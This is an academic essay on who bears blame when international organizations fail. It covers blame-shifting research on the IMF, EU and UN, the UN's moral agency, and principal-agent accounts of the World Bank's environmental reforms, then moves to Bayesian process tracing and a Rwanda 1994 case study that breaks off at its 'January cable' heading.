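Much of the blame over Libya fell on Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council and refused to join military missions. The differences within each pair are too large to be due to chance, although the British newspapers did not clearly fit the pattern. The results do not cleanly separate staff from states, because the remaining statements blamed "the EU", a category that covers both the officials in Brussels and the member states as a group. A speaker who blamed all the governments together would count as blaming the organization.

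The researchers also warn that governments that can't agree on an effective policy have a reason to agree on a symbolic one, because critics will blame them individually for doing nothing but will blame the organization for a policy that fails. By this logic, if the Security Council sends a token force to a war, the public will blame the UN for a mission that its members never equipped to succeed. The newspaper study shows what governments could gain from symbolic policies, but not that they choose them for this purpose.

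Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, found that heads of government in seven countries that borrowed from the IMF between 1997 and 2023 defended it more often than they blamed it. They collected 3,349 of these leaders' speeches and coded the 824 statements about the Fund as blaming it, defending it or neutral. Neutral statements were the most common.

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Leaders who attack the IMF may please angry voters, but they also worry investors and make the next loan harder to negotiate. Leaders of countries with heavy foreign debts and large IMF loans were more likely to defend it. Left-wing leaders blamed it more, and so did leaders who had inherited a programme. Governments that had inherited one blamed the IMF in 26% of their statements, compared with 8% for governments that had signed the deal themselves.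 Attitudes could also harden as the reforms took effect. Argentina's president Néstor Kirchner blamed the IMF in 43% of his statements about it in 2003 and in 74% two years later.

In a further test related to Stone's work on American influence, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues controlled for the terms of the loans and found that governments politically closer to the United States defended the IMF less. They had predicted this because such governments can expect the money to continue even if they break the conditions, and so have less reason to reassure anyone.

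These were unusually large and controversial programmes, which the researchers chose mainly because speeches were available. They also studied only heads of government, who may leave the blaming to their ministers. A debtor's public praise is also weak evidence that the creditor's advice was good.

Even a government that tries to shift blame may fail. In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) used a survey experiment in Pakistan in June 2023 to test whether a government can shift responsibility to the IMF by blaming it openly or by keeping quiet and hoping that others will blame it. Neither strategy worked. This was a single experiment in one country, but the researchers had good reason to expect scapegoating to work there.

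### How secretariats answer back

Secretariats also have reputations to protect. In *Nicht nur wehrlose Sündenböcke!* ("Not just defenceless scapegoats!", 2020), Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl argue that officials choose a defence the public will find plausible, given how much authority the organization has.

Officials can usually ignore an accusation when governments make and carry out all the decisions, because somebody else will point out that the officials were not in charge, and a reply would only annoy the governments and prolong the story. When an organization decides and acts largely on its own, its officials can't plausibly deny responsibility, so they blur it by pointing to difficult circumstances or to others who share the fault. If authority is divided between states and staff, officials need to defend themselves and can credibly blame the governments, so they do so openly. Heinkelmann-Wild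 and Zangl expected this pattern, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, followed it when governments blamed it over three migration policies, on asylum, external borders and access to welfare benefits.

If the theory is right, officials may be quietest when they are least at fault, so their silence would not show that they are to blame. The theory is harder to apply to peacekeeping, where the Security Council makes the decisions and the Secretariat runs the missions. The Secretary-General has strong reasons not to attack governments openly, even though this division of authority might lead us to expect it, because he needs them for troops, money and a second term.

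Public blame is much better evidence of what speakers wanted, and of what the public could see, than of what caused a failure. It can still be a useful lead when several governments name the one that blocked a decision, because a historian can check their claim against votes and offers of troops. But the amount of blame does not measure how much the blocked decision would have achieved, and we cannot learn from it about proposals that officials never made. Newspapers could criticize Germany's abstention over Libya because it was public, but could not have criticized an official for withholding a warning they did not know about.

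### Can the UN have duties at all?

People who blame "the UN" assume that it can have duties. We don't usually say that a crowd, rather than the people in it, had a duty to rescue a drowning man, because a crowd can't make decisions. In *Blood on the UN's hands* (2004), the political theorist Toni Erskine argues that we should be very careful about treating the UN as a moral agent.

Kovras (2011), in *The UN’s Moral Responsibility in the ‘Spill-Over’ of Genocide from Rwanda*, applies criteria for when an organization is a moral agent to the UN. The organization needs an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, a procedure for making decisions, the ability to carry them out, an existence that continues over time and a conception of itself as a unit. The UN clearly outlasts any one crisis and thinks of itself as a single body. To show that it is more than the sum of its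 members, Kovras relies partly on Barnett and Finnemore's account of bureaucratic culture. If the staff have beliefs and aims of their own, it makes more sense to hold the organization itself responsible.

Decision-making is the difficult criterion. Kovras cites the international relations theorist Chris Brown, who objects that the permanent members of the Security Council also pursue their national interests and can veto whatever conflicts with them. When one of them uses its veto, the result is hard to describe as a decision by the UN.

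Erskine (2020), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning*, accepts much of this case. She calls the UN a "transient" moral agent because its capacity to act as a body comes and goes. A veto, unlike an abstention, in effect replaces majority voting with a requirement for unanimity, which undermines the UN's ability to decide anything in its own right. The same reasoning should apply to the UN's capacity to carry out its decisions. If the Security Council authorizes a force and no government will provide the soldiers, the UN has decided to act but can't.

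The UN may still have duties after a disaster it could not prevent. Erskine argues that an organization can learn from moral failure even when its member states and individual officials have not. Her evidence includes the UN's critical 1999 reports on Rwanda and Srebrenica and the reforms that followed. But in 2009, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon acknowledged that many of the reports' institutional recommendations had still not been fully implemented.

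According to Kovras, an agent with a duty is blameworthy only if it also knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. On these grounds he holds the Security Council accountable for mismanaging the refugee crisis that followed the Rwandan genocide and for responding weakly when neighbouring countries violated the territory of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Council consists of states, so blaming the UN for these failures also largely means blaming its members.

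No permanent member vetoed the resolution of April 1994 that withdrew most of the peacekeepers from Rwanda. On Erskine's treatment of the veto, this suggests that the UN was acting as an agent and can bear blame for the decision, because the Council's procedure worked. But a permanent member can often stop a proposal without casting a veto, as the "rule of anticipated reactions" implies. If only formal vetoes count, the great powers can shift responsibility to the UN by settling a question before anyone votes on it. Erskine also asks, in a 2004 article, who should take on the UN's duties when it is incapable of acting. The obvious candidates are the states that still have the means to act, including any state that blocked the decision.

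## The case that the fault lies in how states delegate

An international organization can fail because of the terms on which governments delegated a task to it, even when the governments want the task done and the officials want to do it. The governments may have asked for two things that conflict, or left themselves no way to find out what the staff were doing. Lall uses delegation theory to blame member states that misbehave once an organization exists, while other scholars use it to blame the terms of delegation, which can give sensible people on both sides reasons to act in ways that defeat the purpose of delegating.

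The World Bank's environmental reforms show how this might happen. In the 1980s the Bank financed a highway through the Amazon rainforest in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. According to Brigham Young University's *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*, large numbers of settlers moved in along the finished road, cleared vast areas of forest and brought diseases deadly to the indigenous people. Environmental groups also attacked the Bank over dams on India's Narmada River and a resettlement programme in Indonesia, and the US Congress took up their complaints. The Bank responded in the late 1980s and early 1990s with policies to assess and limit the damage from its projects, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *World Bank's Environmental Reform Agenda*. Political scientists have since argued about how much changed, and why.

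### What states hand over and what they can't see

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional and revocable grant of authority that allows an agent to act for a principal. Governments that delegate development lending share the cost, and they don't each need a staff of engineers and economists who know a hundred countries. Delegation can also make a promise more believable, a benefit that Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2001) discuss in *Theories of Delegation*, their survey of formal models. For example, a government's promise to lend on merit is easier to trust if somebody else picks the borrowers.

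The expertise that makes an agent worth hiring also makes it hard to supervise. Part of the problem is what economists call hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal needs to know. A Bank engineer who has visited a valley may realize that a dam will flood more villages than the loan proposal admits, while the directors who vote on the loan have only the proposal. The other part is hidden action, where the principal sees the result but not the agent's work. If the forest around a new road is gone five years later, the directors can't easily tell whether the staff skimped on the environmental study, the borrowing government ignored it, or the price of beef went up.

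Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" for independent action that the principal doesn't want. An agent can shirk, by making too little effort, or shift policy towards its own preferences, which they call slippage. Slack differs from dysfunction, which is measured against the organization's stated goals rather than what the principals want. Officials who financed a ruinous dam because the member governments wanted it would therefore not be showing slack. The political scientist Daniel Nielson told Brigham Young University that for decades the World Bank "was just doing what its member governments demanded" when it financed construction projects.

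### The tools of control

In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) say states can rein in an errant organization through staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts.

Selection works best when principals can find agents who already share their aims and so need less watching. If the Bank's members wanted greener loans, it could hire ecologists as well as economists. But applicants can misstate their beliefs, and people with the right beliefs may lack the necessary skills.

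Monitoring can mean regular inspection or waiting for someone to complain. Scholars of the US Congress call these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". The World Bank's Board set up a fire alarm in 1993, the Inspection Panel, to which people can complain directly if a project harms them. Complaints give the Board, with little effort on its part, information that the staff and the borrowing government may not want to volunteer, but they reveal only the harm that somebody notices and dares to report.

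Procedural checks make some steps compulsory. For example, the Bank's rules require an environmental assessment before the Board considers a risky project. A check is stronger if the person who signs off on it doesn't gain from the loan.

The contract is the set of instructions, written or unwritten, that a principal gives an agent. It can specify the steps the agent must take or only the goal. Hawkins and colleagues compare a commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill with one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Only the first gives the lieutenant discretion, which is freedom the principal grants on purpose. Autonomy is the freedom that remains after all the controls are in place, and an agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other Security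 Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

All of these tools cost money or time, so a sensible government will put up with some slack. Hawkins and colleagues think states face much the same problem with international organizations as with their own ministries, and that international organizations are not inherently harder to control.

### When the principals disagree

The Bank has nearly 190 member states, whose voting power depends mainly on the shares they hold. They supervise it through an Executive Board, which theorists call a collective principal because the members must agree on an instruction before giving it.

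An invented example shows that staff have more freedom when states disagree and when more votes are needed to overrule the staff. Suppose three states with equal votes rate the strictness of the Bank's environmental checks from 0 to 10. They prefer levels of 2, 5 and 9, and each would rather have a level closer to its own. The staff pick a level, which the states can then replace. If replacing it takes a unanimous vote, the staff can pick anything from 2 to 9 without being overruled, because the state that prefers 2 would oppose raising the level and the state that prefers 9 would oppose lowering it. If two votes are enough, the staff can avoid being overruled only by picking 5, because two of the three states would prefer 5 to any other level. If the states' preferences converge on 4, 5 and 6, the staff can choose only between 4 and 6 without being overruled, even under unanimity.

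Cortell and Peterson build a similar point into their theory in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*. They expect staff to get their way more often when they can act without states' prior approval and when voting rules make it hard for states to stop them.

The Bank's Board decides most questions by majority, which should leave its staff little discretion if, as the example assumes, states know which level the staff have picked and can call a vote without difficulty. But directors considering a loan rely heavily on documents that the staff wrote.

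A single powerful member may also struggle to sway the Board. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that between January 2004 and May 2008 the United States declined to support 34 proposals because they did not meet requirements in American law. The Board approved all 34. The GAO also found that the United States occasionally supported proposals with significant environmental impacts because of other priorities, including economic ones. The US government was itself divided, since Congress wrote the environmental requirements but executive branch officials decided how to vote.

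Nielson and Tierney describe the problem of long delegation chains. American voters elect Congress, which legislates for the Treasury, which instructs the American director on the World Bank's Board, which oversees the Bank's president, who manages the staff. An instruction can weaken or change at any link. States can also bypass the Board and press the staff directly, leaving them with several bosses who make separate demands. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) describes research supporting both pictures. Some scholars find that friends of the United States get fewer and more forgiving loan conditions, and others find that coalitions of states gain influence through the voting rules.

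### Did pressure from governments make the Bank greener?

To find out whether states could change the Bank, Nielson and Tierney sorted all its loans between 1980 and 2000 into environmental, social, agricultural, financial and "traditional" ones, which mostly paid for big infrastructure. Traditional lending made up nearly half the portfolio in 1980, according to Brigham Young University. By 1998 the two leading types were social and environmental, and by about 2003 environmental projects alone made up 17% of the total.

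They found significant improvements after 1985 and after 1992, when congressional leaders were threatening to withhold money. The threat was serious because the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), relied on donors to refill it every few years. Nielson compared the reform to turning an ocean liner. On this reading, delegation worked, though slowly. The member states changed their minds and tightened their controls, and the Bank followed.

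The timing fits, but it doesn't separate the influence of Congress from other pressures. The UN held its Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and environmental groups were pressing the Bank and its members throughout the period. The mix of loans also doesn't show how well the Bank handled any of them, since it could finance more forest reserves and still build roads as carelessly as before.

Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, agreed that principal-agent models could advance the study of international organizations, but she doubted that Nielson and Tierney's model was new and criticized their methods and data. In a companion article the same year, *Explaining the Gaps Between Mandate and Performance*, she argued that the theory's users were too quick to look for slack when an organization fell short of its mandate. States had given the Bank conflicting and complicated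 tasks that any staff would struggle to carry out. She called this "antinomic delegation", after "antinomy", a contradiction between two rules. The members wanted the Bank to lend large sums to governments that needed roads and power stations, and also to protect the environment, which those governments might not want to pay for. The Bank's annual lending is also easy to measure exactly, unlike the number of trees saved by a good environmental assessment.

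Other evidence suggests that World Bank staff kept putting the task that could be counted, approving loans, ahead of protecting the environment. *World Bank Reform in the Post Policy Era*, a law review note of 2001, argues that the Bank tightened its environmental standards but still rewarded staff for the volume of loans approved. It proposes rewarding them for compliance and for the effects of their projects, with the people each project was meant to help taking part in the assessment. In the early 2000s, an outside panel advising the Bank's own evaluators wanted the Bank to hold staff accountable for following its environmental policies. The panel thought that ordinary loans would not take proper account of the environment without a "significant realignment" of staff incentives. Environmental Defense Fund's *Internal Review says World Bank Must Reform its Approach to the Environment* (2008)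 summarizes a later internal evaluation, covering 1990 to 2007, as showing that the Bank still integrated environmental goals poorly. The Fund is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but its summary agrees with the panel's complaint.

Another example with invented numbers shows the incentive problem. Suppose a loan officer's promotion depends on a score. A week of preparing loans adds 3 points and a week of environmental checks adds 1, because managers can count loans. An ambitious officer will do as few checks as the rules allow. Even a keen environmentalist, who gets satisfaction worth another point from a week of checks, will gain more from loans, by 3 to 2. If governments demand better results and managers respond by doubling every score, the gap widens to 6 against 3, so the extra pressure makes the problem worse. But if managers leave the score for loans at 3 and raise the score for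 checks to 4, both officers will switch to checks.

In the real Bank, managers rather than governments set the standards for promotion, so the organization itself set some of the bad terms. Governments could have insisted on better ones, but only by working through several levels of delegation.

In *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, Nielson and Tierney (2005) thanked Gutner for her criticisms and set out to clarify their contribution and answer her questions. Tierney later returned to the measurement problem in *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?* (Powers, Roberts and Tierney 2009), which argued that budgets within each project measure environmental spending more accurately than labels for whole projects or portfolios. That seems right, since a loan labelled "environment" may pay for other things, and a road loan may include money for a wildlife reserve. It also makes the 2003 figures look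 less accurate. But the two sides were partly measuring different things, so they could both be correct if the Bank lent more for the environment while its ordinary projects improved much less.

### Why the Bank says one thing and does another

Weaver's explanation for this gap, in *Hypocrisy Trap*, is that an organization's talk, decisions and actions need not match if different audiences care about different ones. The Bank could satisfy donors and campaigners with a new policy on forests while its staff satisfied borrowers by getting loans out quickly. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because the people who write the policy may believe in it but work in a different part of the Bank from those who negotiate the loans.

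Outside pressure leads the Bank to make promises it will struggle to keep. Bureaucratic culture helps to explain which ones it breaks, because staff find it easier to act on demands that match their training and their idea of a good project. Weaver spent several years on field research and tested her account mainly on the Bank's good governance and anti-corruption campaign and on the Strategic Compact, a reorganization that ran from 1997 to 2001.

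The Bank is caught in the "trap" when outsiders expose the gap. It then risks its legitimacy if it carries on, but it can't easily give up either the promises that donors like or the habits that keep loans moving. In *The hypocrisy of the World Bank*, Weaver (2024) adds principal-agent theory to her earlier account and describes the hypocrisy as often predictable, rational and even desired. If member states desire it, much of the fault lies with them. A government that wants credit at home for a green World Bank, and contracts abroad for its construction firms, may be content with an organization that promises to protect forests while it funds roads.

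### Can the theory say what staff want?

Barnett and Finnemore concede that delegation theory could explain some of the bad behaviour they study, because supervision is difficult and the parties can get stuck in an arrangement that suits neither. But the theory can explain this behaviour only if staff and states want different things, so its users have to assume aims that Barnett and Finnemore find hard to specify in advance.

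Hawkins and colleagues reply that the principal-agent approach requires no particular assumption about anyone's preferences. Researchers take the preferences from a more specific theory, so the agent may be a selfish maximizer or an altruist with limited understanding. This answers the charge that the approach reduces officials to budget-seekers, but it also means that the approach predicts very little until researchers specify the preferences. A researcher who specifies them after seeing what the staff did can make almost any behaviour fit.

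Cortell and Peterson use culture, in the form of professional training and norms, to explain what staff want, and the terms of delegation to explain whether they get it. They expect staff to have independent aims mainly where an organization employs its own professionals, and less where governments lend it their officials. Their examples include the World Health Organization, whose medical staff first issued travel warnings during the SARS epidemic of 2003. The staff acted on their own view of public health, but they also needed at least the tacit support of some member states. Cortell and Peterson admit that professional duty and dependence on states can pull staff in opposite directions, and that only research on each case will show which is stronger.

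Nielson, Tierney and Weaver (2006), in *Bridging the Rationalist-Constructivist Divide*, studied the Strategic Compact and found that reform at the Bank depended on whether reformers could disrupt both staff incentives and staff norms. A new promotion rule may achieve little if economists still regard a big infrastructure loan as the mark of a competent colleague, and so may a course on the Bank's values if the biggest lenders still get promoted. Weaver and Leiteritz (2005), in *Our poverty is a world full of dreams*, argue that changes in outside interests and norms trigger reform, and that the Bank's culture then slows it down and steers it.

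### What this view predicts and the others don't

If the terms of delegation matter in their own right, the same staff working for the same governments should do well at some tasks and badly at others, depending on how clear and measurable each task is. The Bank's record fits this. Lending for environmental projects, which anyone can look up, rose sharply, while complaints persisted about the care staff took over ordinary loans, which is hard to observe. This record doesn't rule out blaming the great powers alone or culture alone. If the great powers were the sole cause, we might expect both lending and care to improve once they wanted a greener Bank, but they may have wanted only the visible part. We might expect a bad culture to hold both back, but it may be able to adopt new labels while keeping old habits.

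Changes in the terms of delegation offer a better test than the pattern of results, especially if the staff and the governments' aims stay much the same. If the Bank rewrote its promotion standards and its economists soon took more care over roads and dams, culture and the wishes of states would not easily explain the improvement. Continued carelessness would count against the delegation view, provided the new standards affected promotions.

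This view and Lall's also predict different effects from a change in the World Bank's funding. In December 2016, donors agreed for the first time to let IDA borrow against its own resources, and the fund grew from $52 billion to $75 billion. *Why the World Bank Can Now Afford to Say No to the United States* (Center for Global Development, 2016) argues that the deal left the Bank freer to refuse American demands. If threats to withhold money had kept the Bank's lending green, as Nielson and Tierney's evidence suggests, weaker threats should have allowed some backsliding. Lall would expect the Bank to perform better as it depended less on governments. A researcher comparing the years before and after would have to account for the new American administration, which took office a month later with its own views on the environment.

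## Can the culture explanation be proved wrong?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A critic could argue that Barnett and Finnemore's culture explanation barely qualifies, because such an observation is harder to name for it than for the delegation view. For example, it would count against the delegation view if the World Bank changed its promotion standards and its economists remained as careless as before.

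### Why almost any failure fits

Barnett and Finnemore describe tendencies rather than laws, so a secretariat with every feature they warn about could perform well without contradicting them. Tendencies can still be tested. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but epidemiologists showed that smoking causes it by comparing large groups of people. A researcher could likewise check whether organizations with vague missions, weak feedback and one dominant profession fail more often than others. But the theory gives no probabilities, so even a tiny difference would be consistent with it.

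A more serious problem is that Barnett and Finnemore's mechanisms cover opposite kinds of behaviour. They argue that UN officials in Bosnia kept to the principle of neutrality where it no longer worked, but when UNHCR relaxed its rule against forced return, they called it the normalization of deviance. If UNHCR had instead refused to send anyone home until no doubt about safety remained, and a million people had spent ten more years in camps, a critic could have called that a pathology too. We cannot predict from the theory whether staff will cling to a rule or bend it, and Barnett and Finnemore add that the mechanisms "interact and feed on each other".

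The culture explanation can be partly tested, because these mechanisms should leave different records. If deviance became normal at UNHCR, its files should show less and less argument over doubtful returns. If staff argued over them as hard in 1995 as in 1980, the returns would need another explanation. A researcher who picks from five mechanisms after reading the files is much less likely to be proved wrong than one who names the mechanism beforehand.

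The reasoning can also become circular. A researcher might say that officials held back a warning because their culture made them timid, then cite the held-back warning as evidence of that culture. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of the culture that doesn't come from the failure. Barnett and Finnemore have some evidence of this kind. For example, Ferguson could have shown that the World Bank misdescribed Lesotho even if every project there had succeeded.

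Another of their examples is Yasushi Akashi, a UN envoy in Cambodia who avoided force and the appearance of taking sides, with some success. He then became the UN's special representative in Yugoslavia. His critics argue that he held to the same rules in Bosnia and so failed to use force to defend the safe areas when it would probably have worked. His record in Cambodia is evidence of what he believed before anything went wrong in Bosnia, but we can't infer from it that governments would have let him use force there if he had believed something else.

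### Explaining how something was possible

Barnett and Finnemore defend their explanation by saying that it answers a different kind of question. They call it "constitutive", which Wendt (1998), in *On Constitution and Causation in International Relations*, contrasts with "causal". When we say that X caused Y, we assume that the two exist separately, that X came first, and that Y would not have happened without X. A constitutive explanation instead describes the structure that gives a thing its properties, and so shows how its behaviour is possible.

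Wendt asks how a slave owner in the American South was able to sell a slave. The owner could sell because people shared an understanding of slavery that included a right of sale. Physical power doesn't explain it, because a parent might have had the power to sell a child but had no right to. The right was part of what slavery meant, so the shared understanding did not exist first and produce the right later.

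Keohane, in a methods textbook written with Gary King and Sidney Verba, classes this sort of account as description. Wendt thinks it explains something, and in the UN's case he seems right. It explains how officials who joined the UN to help people could come to believe that neutrality was the responsible course during a massacre, by describing what neutrality meant to them and why they thought the UN's authority depended on it. A list of Security Council votes doesn't explain how they came to believe this.

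Even under this defence, evidence can show that the theory is wrong. Wendt holds that constitutive theories, like causal ones, are true or false depending on how well they match the world. If UN officials never regarded neutrality as the basis of their authority, Barnett and Finnemore have described the culture wrongly.

The defence also doesn't justify blaming culture for a particular disaster. Wendt gives the example of salt, whose structure explains why it is disposed to dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there. When salt does dissolve, something has changed, and an explanation of that change is causal. Similarly, a bureaucracy may be prone to certain errors without making them. Anyone who says that its culture led to a particular disaster is making a causal claim and has to show that a different culture would have led to a different result. Barnett and Finnemore's own definition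 of "pathology" commits them to such a claim whenever they call something a pathology.

A reviewer of *Rules for the World* judged it a theoretical framework rather than a developed theory, and this defence can protect little more than a framework. Parsons (2015) argues in *Before eclecticism* that scholars who study the influence of ideas especially need to set their accounts against rival ones. He counts the appeal to constitution among four flawed arguments that have limited such competition.

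### "The states wanted it"

People who blame member states can make their own explanation just as hard to refute. They can say that the great powers wanted a rescue if the Security Council sends troops, and that they didn't want one if it doesn't. If the staff do something that no government asked for, they can say that the great powers were content to let them. A researcher who treats the outcome as evidence of what states wanted will never find a case in which they failed to get it.

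The rule of anticipated reactions adds to the problem. States seem to have been in control if they refused a request from the staff, but also if the staff never made one, because the staff may have expected a refusal.

As with culture, the remedy is to look for evidence of the supposed cause that is independent of the outcome. Stone's claim that the IMF makes exceptions for countries important to the United States can be tested, as long as researchers don't judge a country's importance by how leniently the Fund treated it. After a peacekeeping failure, a historian might look for a government's instructions to its ambassador before a vote, or its reply to a request for troops. To show that staff had only bad options, the historian has to identify a better one and find evidence that governments ruled it out.

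### Weighing the clues in a single case

Process tracing means searching within one case for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not. This is difficult because nobody can rerun the case with one cause removed. Wang (2026) offers a partial solution in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*. Different causes can produce the same type of outcome, but the details usually differ. By this reasoning, if staff toned down a warning out of habit, it should resemble their other reports, whichever governments were going to read it. If they toned it down to suit one government, it should leave out whatever that government would have disliked.

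Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to weigh such clues using probabilities. The researcher asks how likely the clue would be if one explanation were true, and how likely it would be if the rival were true. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after seeing the clue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a study of Chile's 2005 tax reform, using six pieces of evidence to compare one explanation with three rivals.

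The culture explanation has to be tested against a specific rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman imagine that the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who might have planted it, but much stronger if the other suspect is a total stranger. Similarly, "it wasn't culture" is too vague to be a rival explanation, because it could mean that states were in control, that the staff lacked information, or that one official was lazy.

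Suppose a historian wants to know why a secretariat gave its governing body only a mild warning before a massacre. She starts by considering culture and state control equally likely explanations. She then learns that staff softened the warning before any state had objected. In this invented example, the probability of that is 0.6 if culture was the cause and 0.3 if states were in control. The second figure is well above zero because staff may soften a warning when they expect states to object. The finding is twice as likely if culture was the cause, so the odds become 2:1 in favour of culture.

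Next she finds an internal memo saying that staff softened the warning because a great power would refuse to act on a stronger one. She estimates that the probability of finding such a memo is 0.1 if the culture explanation is right and 0.5 if the state control explanation is right.

| Clue | Probability if culture | Probability if state control | Odds, culture to state control |
|---|---|---|---|
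| None yet | | | 1:1 |
| Staff softened the warning before any state objected | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2:1 |
| A memo gives a great power's expected refusal as the reason | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2:5 |

The odds are now 5 to 2 against culture, so the probability of state control is about 71%. She has to estimate the two probabilities for the memo given what she already knew. For example, once she knows that staff acted before anyone objected, a memo about an expected objection may be less surprising.

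Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as evidence that somebody said something, which may or may not be true. An official who softened the warning out of habit might have blamed a great power because it made a better excuse. If the historian thinks such excuses are common, she might raise the probability of the memo under the culture explanation from 0.1 to 0.25. The memo would then be only twice as likely under state control as under culture, and the odds would return to even. For the same reason, a private note from the day of the decision should usually count for more than a memoir published after an inquiry.

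The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A reader who began at 4:1 in favour of culture would finish at 8:5, less confident but still blaming the staff. Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000:1, as decisive. The two clues together come to only 4 decibels in favour of state control, just above the smallest noticeable change in sound, which is about 3.

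Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers in such an exercise are partly arbitrary. The main benefit is that two historians who disagree can find the source of their disagreement, such as different starting odds or different views of how often officials invent excuses. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) recalls a colleague's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgments researchers had to make anyway.

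A theory that covers opposite behaviours also gains less support from evidence of either one, because the probabilities it gives them can't add up to more than 1. If the culture explanation gives a probability of 0.5 to staff clinging to a rule and 0.5 to their bending it, neither finding can support it as strongly as it would support a theory that had given that finding a probability of 0.9.

So far the example has assumed that the cause was either culture or state control. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare". Two causes may contribute independently or produce the result only in combination. In either case, evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. *2019 Addendum* (2019), a note accompanying David Collier's article on process tracing, argues that the method is far more valuable once researchers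 allow for these possibilities. Fairfield and Charman handle this by treating each mixture of causes as a separate explanation.

Adding a mixed explanation can change the result a great deal. Suppose the historian also considers that past refusals taught the staff to soften warnings, and they now do it without being told. She judges that this makes the early softening as likely as culture does (0.6) and the memo as likely as state control does (0.5). Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.06 for culture alone, 0.15 for state control alone and 0.30 for the mixture. If all three started out equally likely, their probabilities are now about 12%, 29% and 59%. State control alone has fallen from 71% to 29% without any new evidence. But the mixture can't fit every case, because it requires a history of refusals, and the historian can check whether there was one.

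### What to look for in the record

The following questions would help to separate the two explanations in a real case.

| Question | Answer that favours culture | Answer that favours state control |
|---|---|---|
| When did staff weaken or withhold information? | Before they knew any government's position | After a government objected or made its position clear |
| What reasons did they give one another at the time? | Rules, neutrality or the lessons of earlier missions | What particular governments would refuse to approve or pay for |
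| What did governments know from their own sources? | Little, so they relied on the secretariat | As much as the staff, or more |
| What happened when somebody asked for action anyway? | Governments agreed once they had the facts | Governments refused |
| Did staff use the powers and troops they already had? | No, although no government had stopped them | They tried, but governments withheld permission or support |
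| How did staff behave when no powerful government was likely to object? | As cautiously as ever | More boldly |

The terms of delegation would explain a failure better than culture if the mandate contained conflicting orders and the staff asked governments to clarify them but got no useful answer. Evidence that the same staff had done well at a clearer task for the same governments would strengthen this explanation.

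The most important evidence is what governments knew and how they answered requests, because it helps show whether a bolder secretariat would have changed the outcome. If governments learned the facts from their own embassies, received a clear public request and still refused to act, the secretariat's culture did not cause that failure, however badly the staff behaved. If governments were willing to act but the staff never told them what was happening, the state-centred explanation is wrong.

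## Rwanda, 1994: what the Secretariat withheld and what the great powers decided

Rwanda is an unusually good case for testing these explanations because historians can now read what UN officials and several governments wrote at the time. An official inquiry searched the UN's archives in 1999. In 2014 and 2015, researchers published hundreds of declassified cables and emails from the United States, Britain, New Zealand and the Czech Republic.

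In August 1993 Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, signed a power-sharing agreement at Arusha in Tanzania to end their civil war. That October the Security Council created a peacekeeping mission, the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), to help carry it out. Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded the troops, and Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, a former foreign minister of Cameroon, led the political work. In New York, Boutros Boutros-Ghali was Secretary-General, Kofi Annan headed the peacekeeping department, and Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, handled Rwanda day to day.

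### A small force with a vague mandate

Dallaire's reconnaissance team estimated that the mission needed about 4,500 troops. Officials in New York expected the Council to refuse that many and recommended 2,548. The United Nations' independent inquiry (1999), led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, thought the officials had probably judged the Council correctly. There is good evidence that governments would have refused, since the US delegation had suggested sending a symbolic 100 troops, and even France, which wanted a mission, thought 1,000 would do. The formal record shows only that the Secretariat proposed about 2,500 troops and the Council approved a force of about that size.

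Officials also made mistakes that no government had asked for. In August 1993 a UN human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, published a report that discussed whether massacres of Tutsi amounted to genocide. Dallaire's team didn't know about it, and he told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered his troop numbers if he had known. This looks more like poor coordination between UN offices than a shared belief about neutrality.

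Governments were mostly responsible for the vague mandate. Boutros-Ghali had proposed that UNAMIR help recover illegal weapons. After American amendments, the Council's resolution said only that the mission should contribute to security in Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". Colin Keating, then New Zealand's ambassador, recalled that the Americans first offered clearer wording on the use of force and then withdrew it the next morning. Their new instructions, which he later heard had come from the Pentagon, said that such clarity would turn peacekeeping into an enforcement operation. Keating was speaking at a 2014 conference of former officials, transcribed in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994*.

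In November Dallaire sent New York draft rules of engagement that would have let his troops use force to stop ethnic killings. This partly supports the delegation view, since governments had written an ambiguous mandate and he was asking what it allowed. But the Secretariat never formally replied, and Keating learned of the draft only long afterwards.

### The January cable

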